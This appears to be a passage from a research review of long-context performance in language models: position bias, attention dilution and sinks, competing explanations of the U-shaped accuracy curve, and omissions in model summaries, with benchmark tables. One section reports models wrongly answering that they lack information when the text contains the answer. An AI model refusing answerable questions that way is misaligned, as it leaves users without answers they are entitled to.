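If competing candidates and the work a task requires matter as much as the number of tokens, accuracy should also fall as these increase while the length stays the same. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) kept the prompt at about 128,000 tokens and varied the task. The prompt was a list of about 26,000 random words, and the model had to find five neighbouring words that were in alphabetical order.

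Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at high effort, found the sorted run of five words in a list 97% of the time. When the list also contained eight five-word runs that were sorted except for one swapped pair, it succeeded 1% of the time. When these eight runs were placed near the correct one instead of scattered through the list, it succeeded 98% of the time. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of almost-sorted words is easy to notice and helps the model locate the answer. In another version, the model had to find the longest sorted run, which required remembering the best candidate so far, and it succeeded 23% of the time.

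They also replaced the words with shorter ones, so that 60,000 words fit into the same number of tokens. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. Token count is thus a poor measure of a long text's difficulty, because the same number of tokens now held more than twice as many places where the answer could be.

The models failed mainly because they reached their output limit. Most runs allowed 16,000 tokens of output, including reasoning, and models often used them up by copying long stretches of the list. GPT-5.4 scored 62% on the basic task with that limit and 92% with a limit of 128,000 tokens. A short computer program could solve every version of the test, but for a language model it measures how much searching the model can do in writing as well as how well it reads.

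### What still degrades in the strongest models

By mid-2026, the strongest models could find a fact stated in distinctive words almost as accurately in long texts as in short ones. Their accuracy still fell with length when they had to keep track of something that changed many times or search a whole text for a match among near-matches. None of the studies in this section tested Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how much the newest models have improved.

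The broadest evidence comes from *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and five commercial ones on 512,000 as well. It distinguishes recall, where the text contains the answer, from two tasks in which the model must work the answer out. In state tracking, the model starts from a known situation and applies a series of changes to it. One example describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by a long list of swaps. The model must report where the balls on one table end up. In pattern learning, the model predicts a new case from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games.

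The open model Gemma 4 31B scored 100.0% on recall tests at 8,000 tokens and 99.1% at 128,000. Its score fell much more, from 91.1% to 62.8%, on a test that asks for one particular reply out of several similar ones in a long conversation.

The next table shows the five commercial models' results on state tracking and pattern learning. Each result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average across all models and lengths. The last row shows the results of a simple strategy, such as guessing at random.

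| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 | Pattern learning, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Simple strategy | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

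As the input grew longer, state-tracking scores fell steeply in all five models. Pattern-learning scores fell much less, and GPT-5.6 Terra's even improved. Pattern learning dropped sharply only in weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, whose score went from 0.49 to −0.73. Even constant accuracy on pattern learning is disappointing, because a longer input contains more examples to learn from and accuracy ought to rise.

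At 512,000 tokens, the five models often did no better than the simple strategy on three of the state-tracking tasks, with about 50 questions per task. Length is only part of the reason, because a longer list also contains more swaps, and one missed swap can make the answer wrong. Code would make the cup task easy, but Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on it. They argue that many real situations don't allow such a shortcut, and a court file is probably one of them. Finding out which claims remain after an amended complaint, a partial dismissal and an appeal is a state-tracking problem, and the lawyer has no numbered list of changes to work from.

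More reasoning did not solve the problem. Some open models started writing out every swap and reached their token limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it further to 32,000 mostly did not.

Models can fail even at simple recall when the text is long enough. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote the same facts about thousands of invented star systems, guilds and creatures as plain lines, prose, tables, and Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists). Up to about 64,000 tokens, five models answered 98% to 100% of the recall questions correctly in every format. Beyond that, accuracy depended heavily on the format. At the 128,000-token size, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% on plain lines and between 81.7% and 86.7% on the other three formats. At the 512,000-token size, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on plain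 lines (86.7%) and lowest on Markdown and prose (66.7% each).

These sizes are nominal, since the formats need different numbers of tokens for the same facts. The largest plain version had about 374,000 tokens and the largest table version 512,000, which could account for some of Sonnet's advantage on plain lines. Length can't explain Haiku's result, where the shortest version did worst. No format was best throughout. Each percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times, so small gaps mean little, but a gap of 48 points is unlikely to be chance.

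Many of the errors were refusals. In about three quarters of its wrong answers on the largest Markdown text, Sonnet 5 answered that it had insufficient information, even though the text contained the answer. In a second set of questions, which stated a wrong value and asked whether it was right, Haiku's refusal rate rose from zero at the smallest text size to 89.6% at 128,000 tokens. On a third set, about facts missing from the text, the models never invented an answer in 5,760 attempts, but a model that refused every question would also get a perfect score.

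## Why models weigh parts of a long text unequally

Researchers have proposed several causes for the position effect and the input-length effect, and more than one is probably at work. Some follow from the arithmetic of attention and apply to any text, while others depend on what a model learned in training. Researchers disagree most about what causes the U-shaped accuracy curve. The structural account is that the Transformer's design favours the two ends of a text before any training. The training account is that models learn to favour the ends because some positions matter more in the tasks they train on.

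### More text competes for the same attention

The attention weights for a token add up to 1, so each extra token in the prompt takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one token holds the date a lawyer asked about and has a score of 5, while every other token has a score of 0. With N other tokens,

weight of the date = e^5 ÷ (e^5 + N)

where e^5 is about 148. The last row of the table shows the score that would give the date half of all the weight, which is the natural logarithm of N.

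| Other tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the date | 60% | 13% | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| Score needed for half the weight | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 |

Researchers call this loss of weight "dilution". Making a long text ten times longer cuts the date's weight to about a tenth, but raising its score by only 2.3 points makes up for this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls dilution "softmax crowding" and argues that Transformers struggle to keep the needed passage's score far enough above the rest. Still, strong models find distinctive facts in texts of more than 100,000 tokens, so they can evidently learn a large enough margin when the passage is easy to recognise.

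If 100 of the 1,000 other tokens are distractors that also belong to dates and have a score of 4, the weight of the right date falls from 13% to 2.3%. Lengthening the text to about 6,400 irrelevant tokens would have the same effect. This fits the experiments in which a few near-misses did more damage than a lot of unrelated text.

Dilution can't explain the U shape, because the formula doesn't include the token's position. It also can't explain all of the input-length effect, since accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues blocked attention to the filler. This makes the distance between the evidence and the question, and therefore the way models represent position, a likely cause.

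### Early tokens enter many later calculations

In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, a rule called causal masking. In the first layer, the second token takes in some information from the first. In the next layer, the third token takes in information from the second, which by then includes some from the first. Information from the first token can therefore reach the end of the text by many more routes than information from a late token.

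A text of five tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose that in each layer every token takes a plain average of itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much of the last token's result comes from each of the original tokens, in percent:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 layer | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| After 2 layers | 45.7 | 25.7 | 15.7 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
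| After 3 layers | 66.8 | 21.1 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They assumed a network made only of attention layers, with limits on the size of its learned numbers. As layers are added, the share that comes from the first token approaches 100%, whatever the text says. The proof relies on the fact that softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so no route from the first token closes completely. Letting each token reach back only a limited distance slows the process but doesn't stop it.

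The team also trained small networks to match a query with one of eight labelled items. The right item was equally likely to appear at any position in the training data, yet the networks were biased towards early items, and deeper networks were more biased. Large language models have dozens of layers, but the first token doesn't end up with all the influence on their output, so something must counteract this bias.

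### What favours recent tokens

One such force is the residual connection, through which a layer adds its result to what the token already holds instead of replacing it. Suppose that in the five-token example each layer adds half of the old numbers to half of the average. After three layers, the shares of the five tokens are 33.0%, 19.8%, 14.4%, 11.3% and 21.6%, so the last token has a larger share than each of the three before it. After ten such layers, the first token's share is 85%. The distribution therefore depends on the number of layers and on how much each one mixes in.

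Position encodings are another force. Apart from causal masking, attention takes no account of word order, so designers build position into the scores. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

score = score from content − m × distance

Subtracting m × distance from a token's score multiplies its weight by e^(−m × distance), before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. With m = 0.001, a token 1,000 places back keeps 37% of its unscaled weight, and a token 5,000 places back keeps less than 1%. The more common method, RoPE, rotates the lists of numbers behind each score by an angle that grows with position, so the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. Wu and colleagues showed that RoPE can also favour nearby tokens, though much more weakly. Their result holds only while the slowest rotation totals less than half a turn across the text, which at a typical 1/10,000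 radian per token means up to about 31,000 tokens.

Over many layers the distance penalty competes with causal masking. For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues calculated the distance at which an earlier token has the most influence:

distance of greatest influence = number of layers ÷ (e^m − 1)

With 24 layers and m = 0.01, influence peaks about 2,400 tokens back, and with 48 layers about 4,800. In a longer text, this peak would fall inside the text rather than at either end, so causal masking and a distance penalty don't by themselves produce a U shape, in which the middle has the least influence.

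In four trained models, Rahimi and colleagues measured how much each position contributed to the next word in passages of ten words. In the early layers, the last fifth of the positions had 30% to 40% of the importance. That share grew with depth, and in the final layer the last token had almost all of the importance. The first positions mattered most in the early layers. The method measures the numbers stored at each position in a given layer, and by the late layers, the numbers at recent positions already include information from early ones, so these results don't contradict the theorem about the first token.

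### Attention sinks

A model has to place its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is useful, because the weights must add up to 1. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models put much of this surplus attention on the first few tokens, and named those tokens attention sinks. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, so they are easy to use as sinks.

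In one experiment, Llama-2-13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158; a perfect predictor would score 1. When the model kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

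Attention sinks can take up a large share of a model's attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers. Adding a gate, a learned control that can reduce the contribution of a set of attention weights to almost nothing, cut this to 4.8%. At 128,000 tokens, beyond the length it had trained on, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long inputs, compared with 31.7 without the gate.

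Sinks may not cause the weak middle, because much of the weight they put on the first token may be surplus rather than weight taken from the needed passage. Rizwan and colleagues also trained four models of about a million parameters each, and found that the size of the sink and the position bias changed independently of each other. Removing the sink may therefore leave the position bias in place. However, the gate didn't shrink the sink in these small models as it had in the large one, so the findings may not carry over to larger models.

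Training seems to create the sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that they appear only after effective training on enough data, and that they don't appear in models of up to a billion parameters if the attention weights don't have to add up to 1. Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of the sink from one of their models by changing only its training objective.

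### The structural account

The strongest version of the structural account comes from Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, who argues that the U shape exists in a network before it has learned anything. In an untrained network the scores are random and close to zero, so each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, as in the five-token example. Chowdhury leaves out the parts of the network that process each token separately, and calculates how much a small change at each position would alter the result at the last token. With attention alone and a very long text,

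influence at position x = (ln(1/x))^(H − 1) ÷ (H − 1)!

where x runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end and H is the number of layers. A value of 1 is an even share. With one layer the influence is 1 everywhere. With three layers it is 2.65 a tenth of the way into the text, 0.24 in the middle and 0.006 nine tenths of the way in.

Residual connections add a separate spike at the last token. If each of 24 layers takes a tenth of its result from attention, the full formula gives 7.4 at 1% of the way into the text, 0.46 in the middle and 0.21 just before the end. The last token alone has 8% of the total influence. Influence is therefore lowest just before the last token, as in the five-token example.

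A spike in influence on the last token doesn't help the model use a passage at the end of the document, because in a real prompt that token usually belongs to the question or the formatting. In a trained model, Chowdhury found that the high influence extended back over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, and attributed this to learning. So the proof explains the advantage of passages at the start, but the advantage of passages near the end needs another cause, such as position encodings or training.

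Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, using texts of 2,048 tokens. Before training, the predicted and measured influence of the positions had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE hardly changed the influence curve, since rotating random numbers gives equally random numbers. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times in the trained version.

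In another run, Chowdhury trained a fresh copy for 100 steps and measured it on ten texts at each step. Sharp peaks appeared within about 50 steps, but the valley in the middle remained and became deeper relative to the last token. Chowdhury attributes this to the middle tokens' weak influence on the output, which also weakens the training signal that could teach the model to use them. The result also fits the training account, because the valley deepened as the model learned. However, the run was very small, and the valley would look deeper relative to the last token if only that token's influence had grown.

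*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) studies trained models and identifies three forces. Causal masking favours early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings favour recent ones. The paper also explains why the first token doesn't come to dominate in deep models, a question Wu and colleagues had left open. In each layer, part of a token's updated representation comes from attention and the rest from the residual connection. If the sum of the attention shares stays below a finite limit as layers are added, later tokens keep some influence. If the sum grows without limit, the first token dominates.

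To check the theory, the team measured the attention shares in ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used the shares to predict how influence would spread over the text, and compared the prediction with the measured influence. The error is the average distance, as a fraction of the text, that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average error was 0.62 when the prediction used attention alone, 0.60 when it assumed a half-and-half mix in every layer, and 0.09 when it used the measured shares. For the ALiBi models, the prediction didn't use the content of the texts.

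This is good evidence about influence, but the theory still depends on training because the shares come from trained models, an objection Chowdhury also makes. For the RoPE models, the team also used averages of how the trained network moves information. Most importantly, neither study measured whether models answered questions correctly. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence measures retrieval.

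Huan and Yuan (2026) also argue mathematically, in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, that the U shape is not inevitable. They analysed a similar network without assuming particular values for its learned parameters, and found that causal masking can strengthen the influence of early tokens and residual connections can preserve an existing preference for recent ones, but neither forces a U shape by itself. They list conditions under which the middle must have the least influence, and whether these hold depends on the data and on what the network has learned.

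### The training account

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, treat the U shape as a reasonable adaptation to a mixture of tasks. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, which makes every position equally important. Another was to repeat the last few nouns, with the number chosen at random from one to seven. This task therefore required the last noun in every trial, but the seventh from the end in only one trial in seven.

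Models that learned to repeat a whole list of nouns recalled nearly all of it and usually began their answers with the first nouns. Models that learned the other task did best on the nouns nearest the end. When GPT-2 learned both tasks together, its accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, higher at the beginning and end of the list than in the middle. The training data contained no news stories or search results with the important part at the top, so the combination of tasks produced this curve.

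The whole-list task doesn't favour the start, so the advantage there still needs explaining. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on the same task. A recurrent network, an older design that processes a text strictly in order, also began with the first nouns. T5, whose attention runs in both directions over the input, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. The start advantage thus seems to need both training on a task that uses the whole text and a design that processes the text in order.

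Sinks also played a part. When the team disrupted the layers with strong sinks, recall fell most at the start of the list, and GPT-2's U shape disappeared. Recall of the last few nouns hardly changed. Disrupting attention to any other position reduced recall only around that position. Because the intervention disrupted whole attention layers, the sinks may not be responsible for all of the loss.

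Wu and colleagues' theorem belongs to the structural account, but their experiments provide some of the best support for the training account. Their small networks didn't produce a U-shaped pattern when the right item was equally likely to appear at any position in the training examples. The pattern appeared when the right item was always first or last in training and the network had position encodings. Without position encodings, networks with causal masking learned to favour only the start.

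These experiments show that a particular mixture of training tasks can produce a U-shaped pattern, but not that ordinary training text contains that mixture. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) gives more direct evidence by following a large model, Hunyuan-A13B, through further training on long texts. At first, in inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model predicted the answer especially badly when the needed passage was 30% to 80% of the way through. Its predictions for passages in the middle improved substantially with more training, although its design stayed the same.

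One reason may be that long distances are rare in training. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 4,086 pairs of tokens stand 10 places apart and only 96 stand 4,000 places apart. No pair stands 5,000 places apart, so such a text gives the model no practice at that distance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes a similar argument about rare combinations of positions. The rarity of long distances could also explain why Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage of the start disappeared as a text filled the window. Causal masking alone would not explain this change, because it works the same way however full the window is.

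### Models without causal masking

Diffusion language models can help test whether causal masking causes the advantage at the start of a text, because they don't use it. They begin with a row of blanks for the answer and fill in several at a time over many rounds, and each token can draw on tokens before and after it. If masking is the cause, these models shouldn't have that advantage.

Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Prefilling-dLLM*, tested one such model, Dream-7B, by placing the needed passage at ten positions and asking 30 questions at each. In texts of up to 4,000 tokens, Dream answered every question correctly. In texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell as the passage moved further from the answer, and it did not rise again when the passage was at the start of the text. Attention from the answer to the text also fell quickly with distance, apart from peaks at a few tokens,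 such as those marking boundaries between segments.

The missing start advantage supports the structural account and matches the result for T5. But Dream had trained on texts of up to 2,000 tokens, and the team stretched its position encodings to handle longer ones. The position effect appeared only well beyond the trained length, which fits the training account. Perfect scores on the shorter texts might mean the questions were too easy to reveal an effect. Dream also differs from ordinary language models in more than its masking, so this comparison alone can't isolate the cause.

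### Locating a passage without using it

All of these causes affect how much information from a passage reaches the end of the prompt. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a wrong answer always means that the information did not arrive. They used the two tasks from the original lost-in-the-middle experiments, with 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 passages in each prompt. For each layer of three small open models, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the needed item's position from the model's internal numbers at the last token.

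On the identifier task, the probe could always locate the needed pair almost perfectly from at least one layer, even when the model answered incorrectly. On the passages, the best probe was right more often than the model at every position. The team called this pattern "know but don't tell", meaning that the model's internal numbers encoded the location of the passage, but the model failed to turn that into a correct answer.

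The result counts against the idea that the model simply overlooks a passage in the middle, but it has two limits. Locating a passage is easier than reading it and giving the answer, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode the location without being able to use the content. The comparison also uses the best layer for each position, which makes the probe look more accurate.

Models may fail partly because they locate the needed item only in later layers. The probes needed more layers to find an item in the middle of the input. In further tests with 35 to 50 passages, the model answered correctly less often when the probe reached its best accuracy at a later layer. A model that locates a passage late has fewer layers left to extract the answer. The experiment shows only a correlation, since a passage that is hard to use for some other reason could also be slow to locate.

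### The shallow curves of large models

The structural account is hardest to reconcile with strong models whose accuracy barely depends on position. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found no weakness in the middle of long texts when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions about them. McKinnon works at Google, which makes the model, but the result agrees with the small gaps that others found in large models. If causal masking and residual connections determined the accuracy curve, larger models of the same basic design should show the same U-shaped curve, and deeper ones should favour the start of the text more strongly.

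Influence still spread unevenly over the text in the largest models that Herasimchyk and colleagues studied. This may be harmless on an easy question, because a strong model needs only a little information from the right passage. It would matter more when many similar passages compete, which would fit the large drops that Zhang and colleagues found among similar problems. Confirming this would require measuring influence and accuracy in the same model on the same questions.

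The training account explains the shallow curves better, though it doesn't predict how shallow they should be. The billion-parameter Llama that learned both list tasks recalled nearly every noun, but it began its answers from either end of the list. It had learned the same preferences as GPT-2 and had enough capacity to recall the middle as well. Differences in training could also explain why models of similar design differ, as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 did in 2023. But companies rarely publish enough detail about their training data to test this.

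Neither account explains why models scored better on shuffled text in Chroma's study, since shuffling changes neither the causal masking nor the models' training. If anything, ordinary training text should have prepared the models better for coherent essays than for shuffled ones.

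## Which details go missing from answers and summaries

A summary of a court file leaves out almost everything in the file, so a missing fact is not necessarily a mistake. An omission is a fact that the task called for and the source contains, but the answer lacks. Coverage, or recall of facts, is the share of the called-for facts that the answer includes. If the task called for ten facts from the file and the answer has seven, coverage is 70% and there are three omissions, however many other facts the file contains. Deciding which facts the task called for is the hard part.

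### Omission, invention and compression

An answer can also state something that the source doesn't support, such as a hearing that never took place. Invention lowers faithfulness and omission lowers coverage, so an answer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares long answers by models and by human experts to the same questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out 68 pieces of information that the experts had included, and added 51 that they had not. All 51 additions were faithful to the papers, and the comparison found no inventions or distortions. Checking every sentence of Gemini's answers against the papers would therefore have turned up no errors and missed the 68 omissions. The models also tended to leave out the same information,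 so a second model's answer might not have filled the gaps.

Legitimate compression can be hard to tell from omission, because both leave true facts out of the answer. In one court file from the study by Dou and colleagues, a woman challenged her immigration detention. An expert summarised the file in 496 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 498. The expert mentioned the court's refusal to let her attend a hearing in person. Gemini left this out but included the amount of her bond, $20,000, and her weight loss in detention, which the expert left out. The refusal had little bearing on whether the detention was lawful, so a 500-word summary can reasonably skip it. But for a reader who studies detainees' access to the courts, leaving it out is an omission. A fact-by-fact comparison with the expert's summary would count it as missing in either case.

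Evaluators can reduce the problem by telling the model which facts matter. Dou and colleagues put the definitions of their 26 checklist items into the prompt, so a model that left out a settlement had left out something the prompt asked for. Evaluators can also rate the importance of each fact. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAMLET, a test built on novels, for which GPT-4o discarded facts that were inaccurate, subjective or trivial. Importance was harder to judge than accuracy. Human experts agreed with 99% of the model's decisions to accept a fact as accurate, but with only 90% of its decisions to accept one as significant.

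Models may also differ from people in which details they treat as important. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites a study of 13 models whose judgments of importance matched people's only weakly. It objects that the study did not adjust for a passage's position or length, and that doing so can change the result substantially.

### Where summaries take their content from

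The content a summary keeps can help show what it is likely to lose. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) traced this content for six models and ten collections of texts, including news stories, scientific papers, government reports and television transcripts. They searched the source for every pair of neighbouring words in a summary, then divided the source into 20 equal parts and counted the matches in each. Human summaries drew more on the beginning of the text in eight of the ten collections, and the models' summaries drew on it much more heavily in all ten.

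Some of this happened because the models' context windows held only 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, so a model often never received the end of a long text. Ravaut and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the text that had fitted into the window, this time matching whole sentences. The first and last tenths of that text supplied far more of the summaries than any other part. In the television transcripts and one collection of medical papers, every model's curve was U-shaped. Because the windows differed in size, the last tenth was a different part of the document for each model, and it is unlikely that the most important material was there every time.

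Matching by shared words misses content that a model has thoroughly reworded. It also can't show whether a sentence belonged in the summary, and the beginning of a document often deserves extra attention. The reader-highlights paper cites an earlier summariser that chose sentences by position alone and scored 40.08 on a word-overlap measure, against 41.31 for the full system.

#### The shuffling test

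In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) shuffled the text to separate a model's habit from the structure of the document. They used the section of American companies' annual reports in which management discusses the year's results, which averaged about 17,000 words. They traced the summary sentences copied almost verbatim from the report, which made up 31% to 42% of the sentences in summaries by GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 2. In GPT-4's summaries, more than 60% of the traced content came from the first fifth of the report and less than 10% from the middle.

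This section of a report usually opens with an overview, so a good human summariser might also rely on the first fifth. The researchers put the paragraphs in random order and asked for new summaries. A model that recognises important content should still choose the overview, while one that simply favours the start should use whatever paragraphs are now there. Claude 2 drew evenly on all parts of the shuffled text, and much of what it chose had come from the beginning of the original report. GPT-4 continued to favour the start. The GPT-4 result comes from only 100 shuffled reports, and for both models the method traces less than half of the summary back to the report. Still, the two models had produced similar patterns on the original reports for different reasons.

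In the same study, GPT-4's summaries averaged 422 words and 5.8 numbers, while Claude 2.0's averaged 224 words and 11.1 numbers. The longer summaries had about half as many of the details that a financial analyst would look for. Claude 2.0 used about one in 16 of the numbers that appeared in both the report's text and a table, one in 30 of those that appeared only in the text, and one in 320 of those that appeared only in a table. Part of this difference may be good judgement, since managers are likely to repeat the figures that matter most.

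#### Several articles in one prompt

The evidence is mixed on whether the order of the articles affects summaries of several news articles on one subject. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that summaries were closer in meaning to the article the model received first. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) put a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first, or ordered them at random, and found almost no effect in models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The differences in ROUGE-1, the share of words in common with a reference summary, were typically below 0.02.

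The two results may be compatible, because the measures differ. A summary that takes more from the first article and less from the others can share as many words with the reference as before, so its ROUGE-1 score would hardly change.

#### Content from memory

A summary can also include facts that the model learned in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared two kinds of summaries of 25 well-known books, which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote either from the full text or from memory. The summaries from the full text were better overall, but for a few books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, those from memory were better in many comparisons. The judge was also a model, and it may have preferred the familiar account of a famous book. Because a model may summarize a famous book well with little use of the text in the prompt, HAMLET uses new novels, much as Dou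 and colleagues used recent lawsuits.

### Main themes and fine details

Deng and colleagues built HAMLET on 16 novels averaging about 100,000 tokens, nearly all published between December 2024 and January 2025. They cut each novel into passages of about 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o extract the key facts of each passage at three levels. For example, a main theme might be that a detective loses her partner's trust, a supporting point that she hid a letter from him, and a fine detail that the letter was in her coat. GPT-4o then wrote two questions about each passage, one about its meaning and one about its plot, for a total of 814. The six main models received the whole novel with one question at a time and answered each question with a summary. The researchers computed recall against the key facts of the passage that the question was about.

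On questions about meaning, recall was 0.76 to 0.90 for main themes, 0.43 to 0.54 for supporting points and 0.11 to 0.27 for fine details, depending on the model and the part of the novel. Recall was somewhat higher on plot questions, at 0.77 to 0.95, 0.43 to 0.64 and 0.15 to 0.38 respectively. An answer could therefore be right about a passage in general but leave out most of its details.

Leaving out a detail is not always a fault. Each question had about 27 key facts on average, 16 of them fine details, and a typical answer contained about ten of the 27. Because the questions ask for a summary, a sensible person might also leave out most of the fine details. HAMLET has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show how many details a good answer should contain. The filter for trivial facts helps a little. Together with the checks for accuracy and objectivity, it removed 30% of the fine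 details but only 4% of the main themes. The experts still disagreed with one in ten of its decisions to keep a fact as significant.

Comparing different parts of the novel largely avoids this objection, because the questions ask for the same kind of summary wherever the passage stands. Averaged over the six models, recall was:

| Part of the novel | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
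|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main themes, plot questions | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Supporting points, plot questions | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Fine details, plot questions | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Fine details, questions about meaning | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Deng and colleagues describe this as the lost-in-the-middle effect, with recall of fine details up to 0.10 lower in the middle than at the beginning or end. The averages, however, mostly show better recall at the end. Recall of plot details was 0.24 in the first fifth and 0.22 or 0.23 in the middle, a difference too small to matter. The length of the novels could explain part of this pattern. The average novel filled almost 80% of the 128,000-token window that four of the six models had, and Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage of the start shrinks sharply once a text fills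 more than half of the window. The content of the novels could also contribute, since final chapters tend to resolve the plot and their events may be easier to summarise.

Recall depended much more on the level of detail than on position in the novel. Recall of plot details differed by at most 0.09 between the best-recalled and worst-recalled parts of the novel, while recall of fine details was about 0.6 lower than recall of main themes. Even if a user placed the important chapter at the end of the prompt, the model would still miss most of its details.

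Longer answers didn't contain more of the key facts. The correlation between an answer's length and its recall was 0.02 for main themes, −0.02 for supporting points and −0.09 for fine details. These figures pool all the models, and each model determined the length of its own answers, so they don't show whether asking one model for a longer answer to the same question would change its recall.

HAMLET also casts some doubt on the idea that models omit far more than they invent. Depending on the model, only 45% to 64% of the sentences in its answers counted as faithful, and in 95% of the errors, the sentence contained something that the passage did not. But the scorer received only the 4,000-token passage, not the novel, so a sentence that was true of another chapter could count as an invention. Models both omit and invent details, and one problem can worsen as the other improves. A version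 of Qwen2.5-32B trained to reason before answering had 0.07 lower recall and 0.13 higher faithfulness than the ordinary version.

### Twelve models and a hundred lawsuits

Dou and colleagues measured omission against summaries written by legal experts, so their study is the most direct evidence on professional work. It tested models from 2025. The table gives each model's precision and recall over all 100 cases, then its recall and average summary length for the shortest files (about 32,000 tokens) and the longest (about 512,000). The percentages are based on the 26-item checklist.

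| Model | Precision | Recall | Recall, shortest files | Recall, longest files | Words, shortest files | Words, longest files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 405 | 560 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 543 | 536 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 41.9 | 614 | 779 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 537 | 567 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 584 | 767 |
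| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 960 | 840 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 61.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 | 37.2 | 363 | 379 |
| Qwen3 32B | 63.0 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 34.1 | 352 | 371 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.1 | 43.4 | 53.7 | 32.1 | 286 | 331 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 69.3 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 290 | 318 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9 | 38.0 | 46.4 | 25.7 | 281 | 244 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7 | 37.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 | 273 | 268 |
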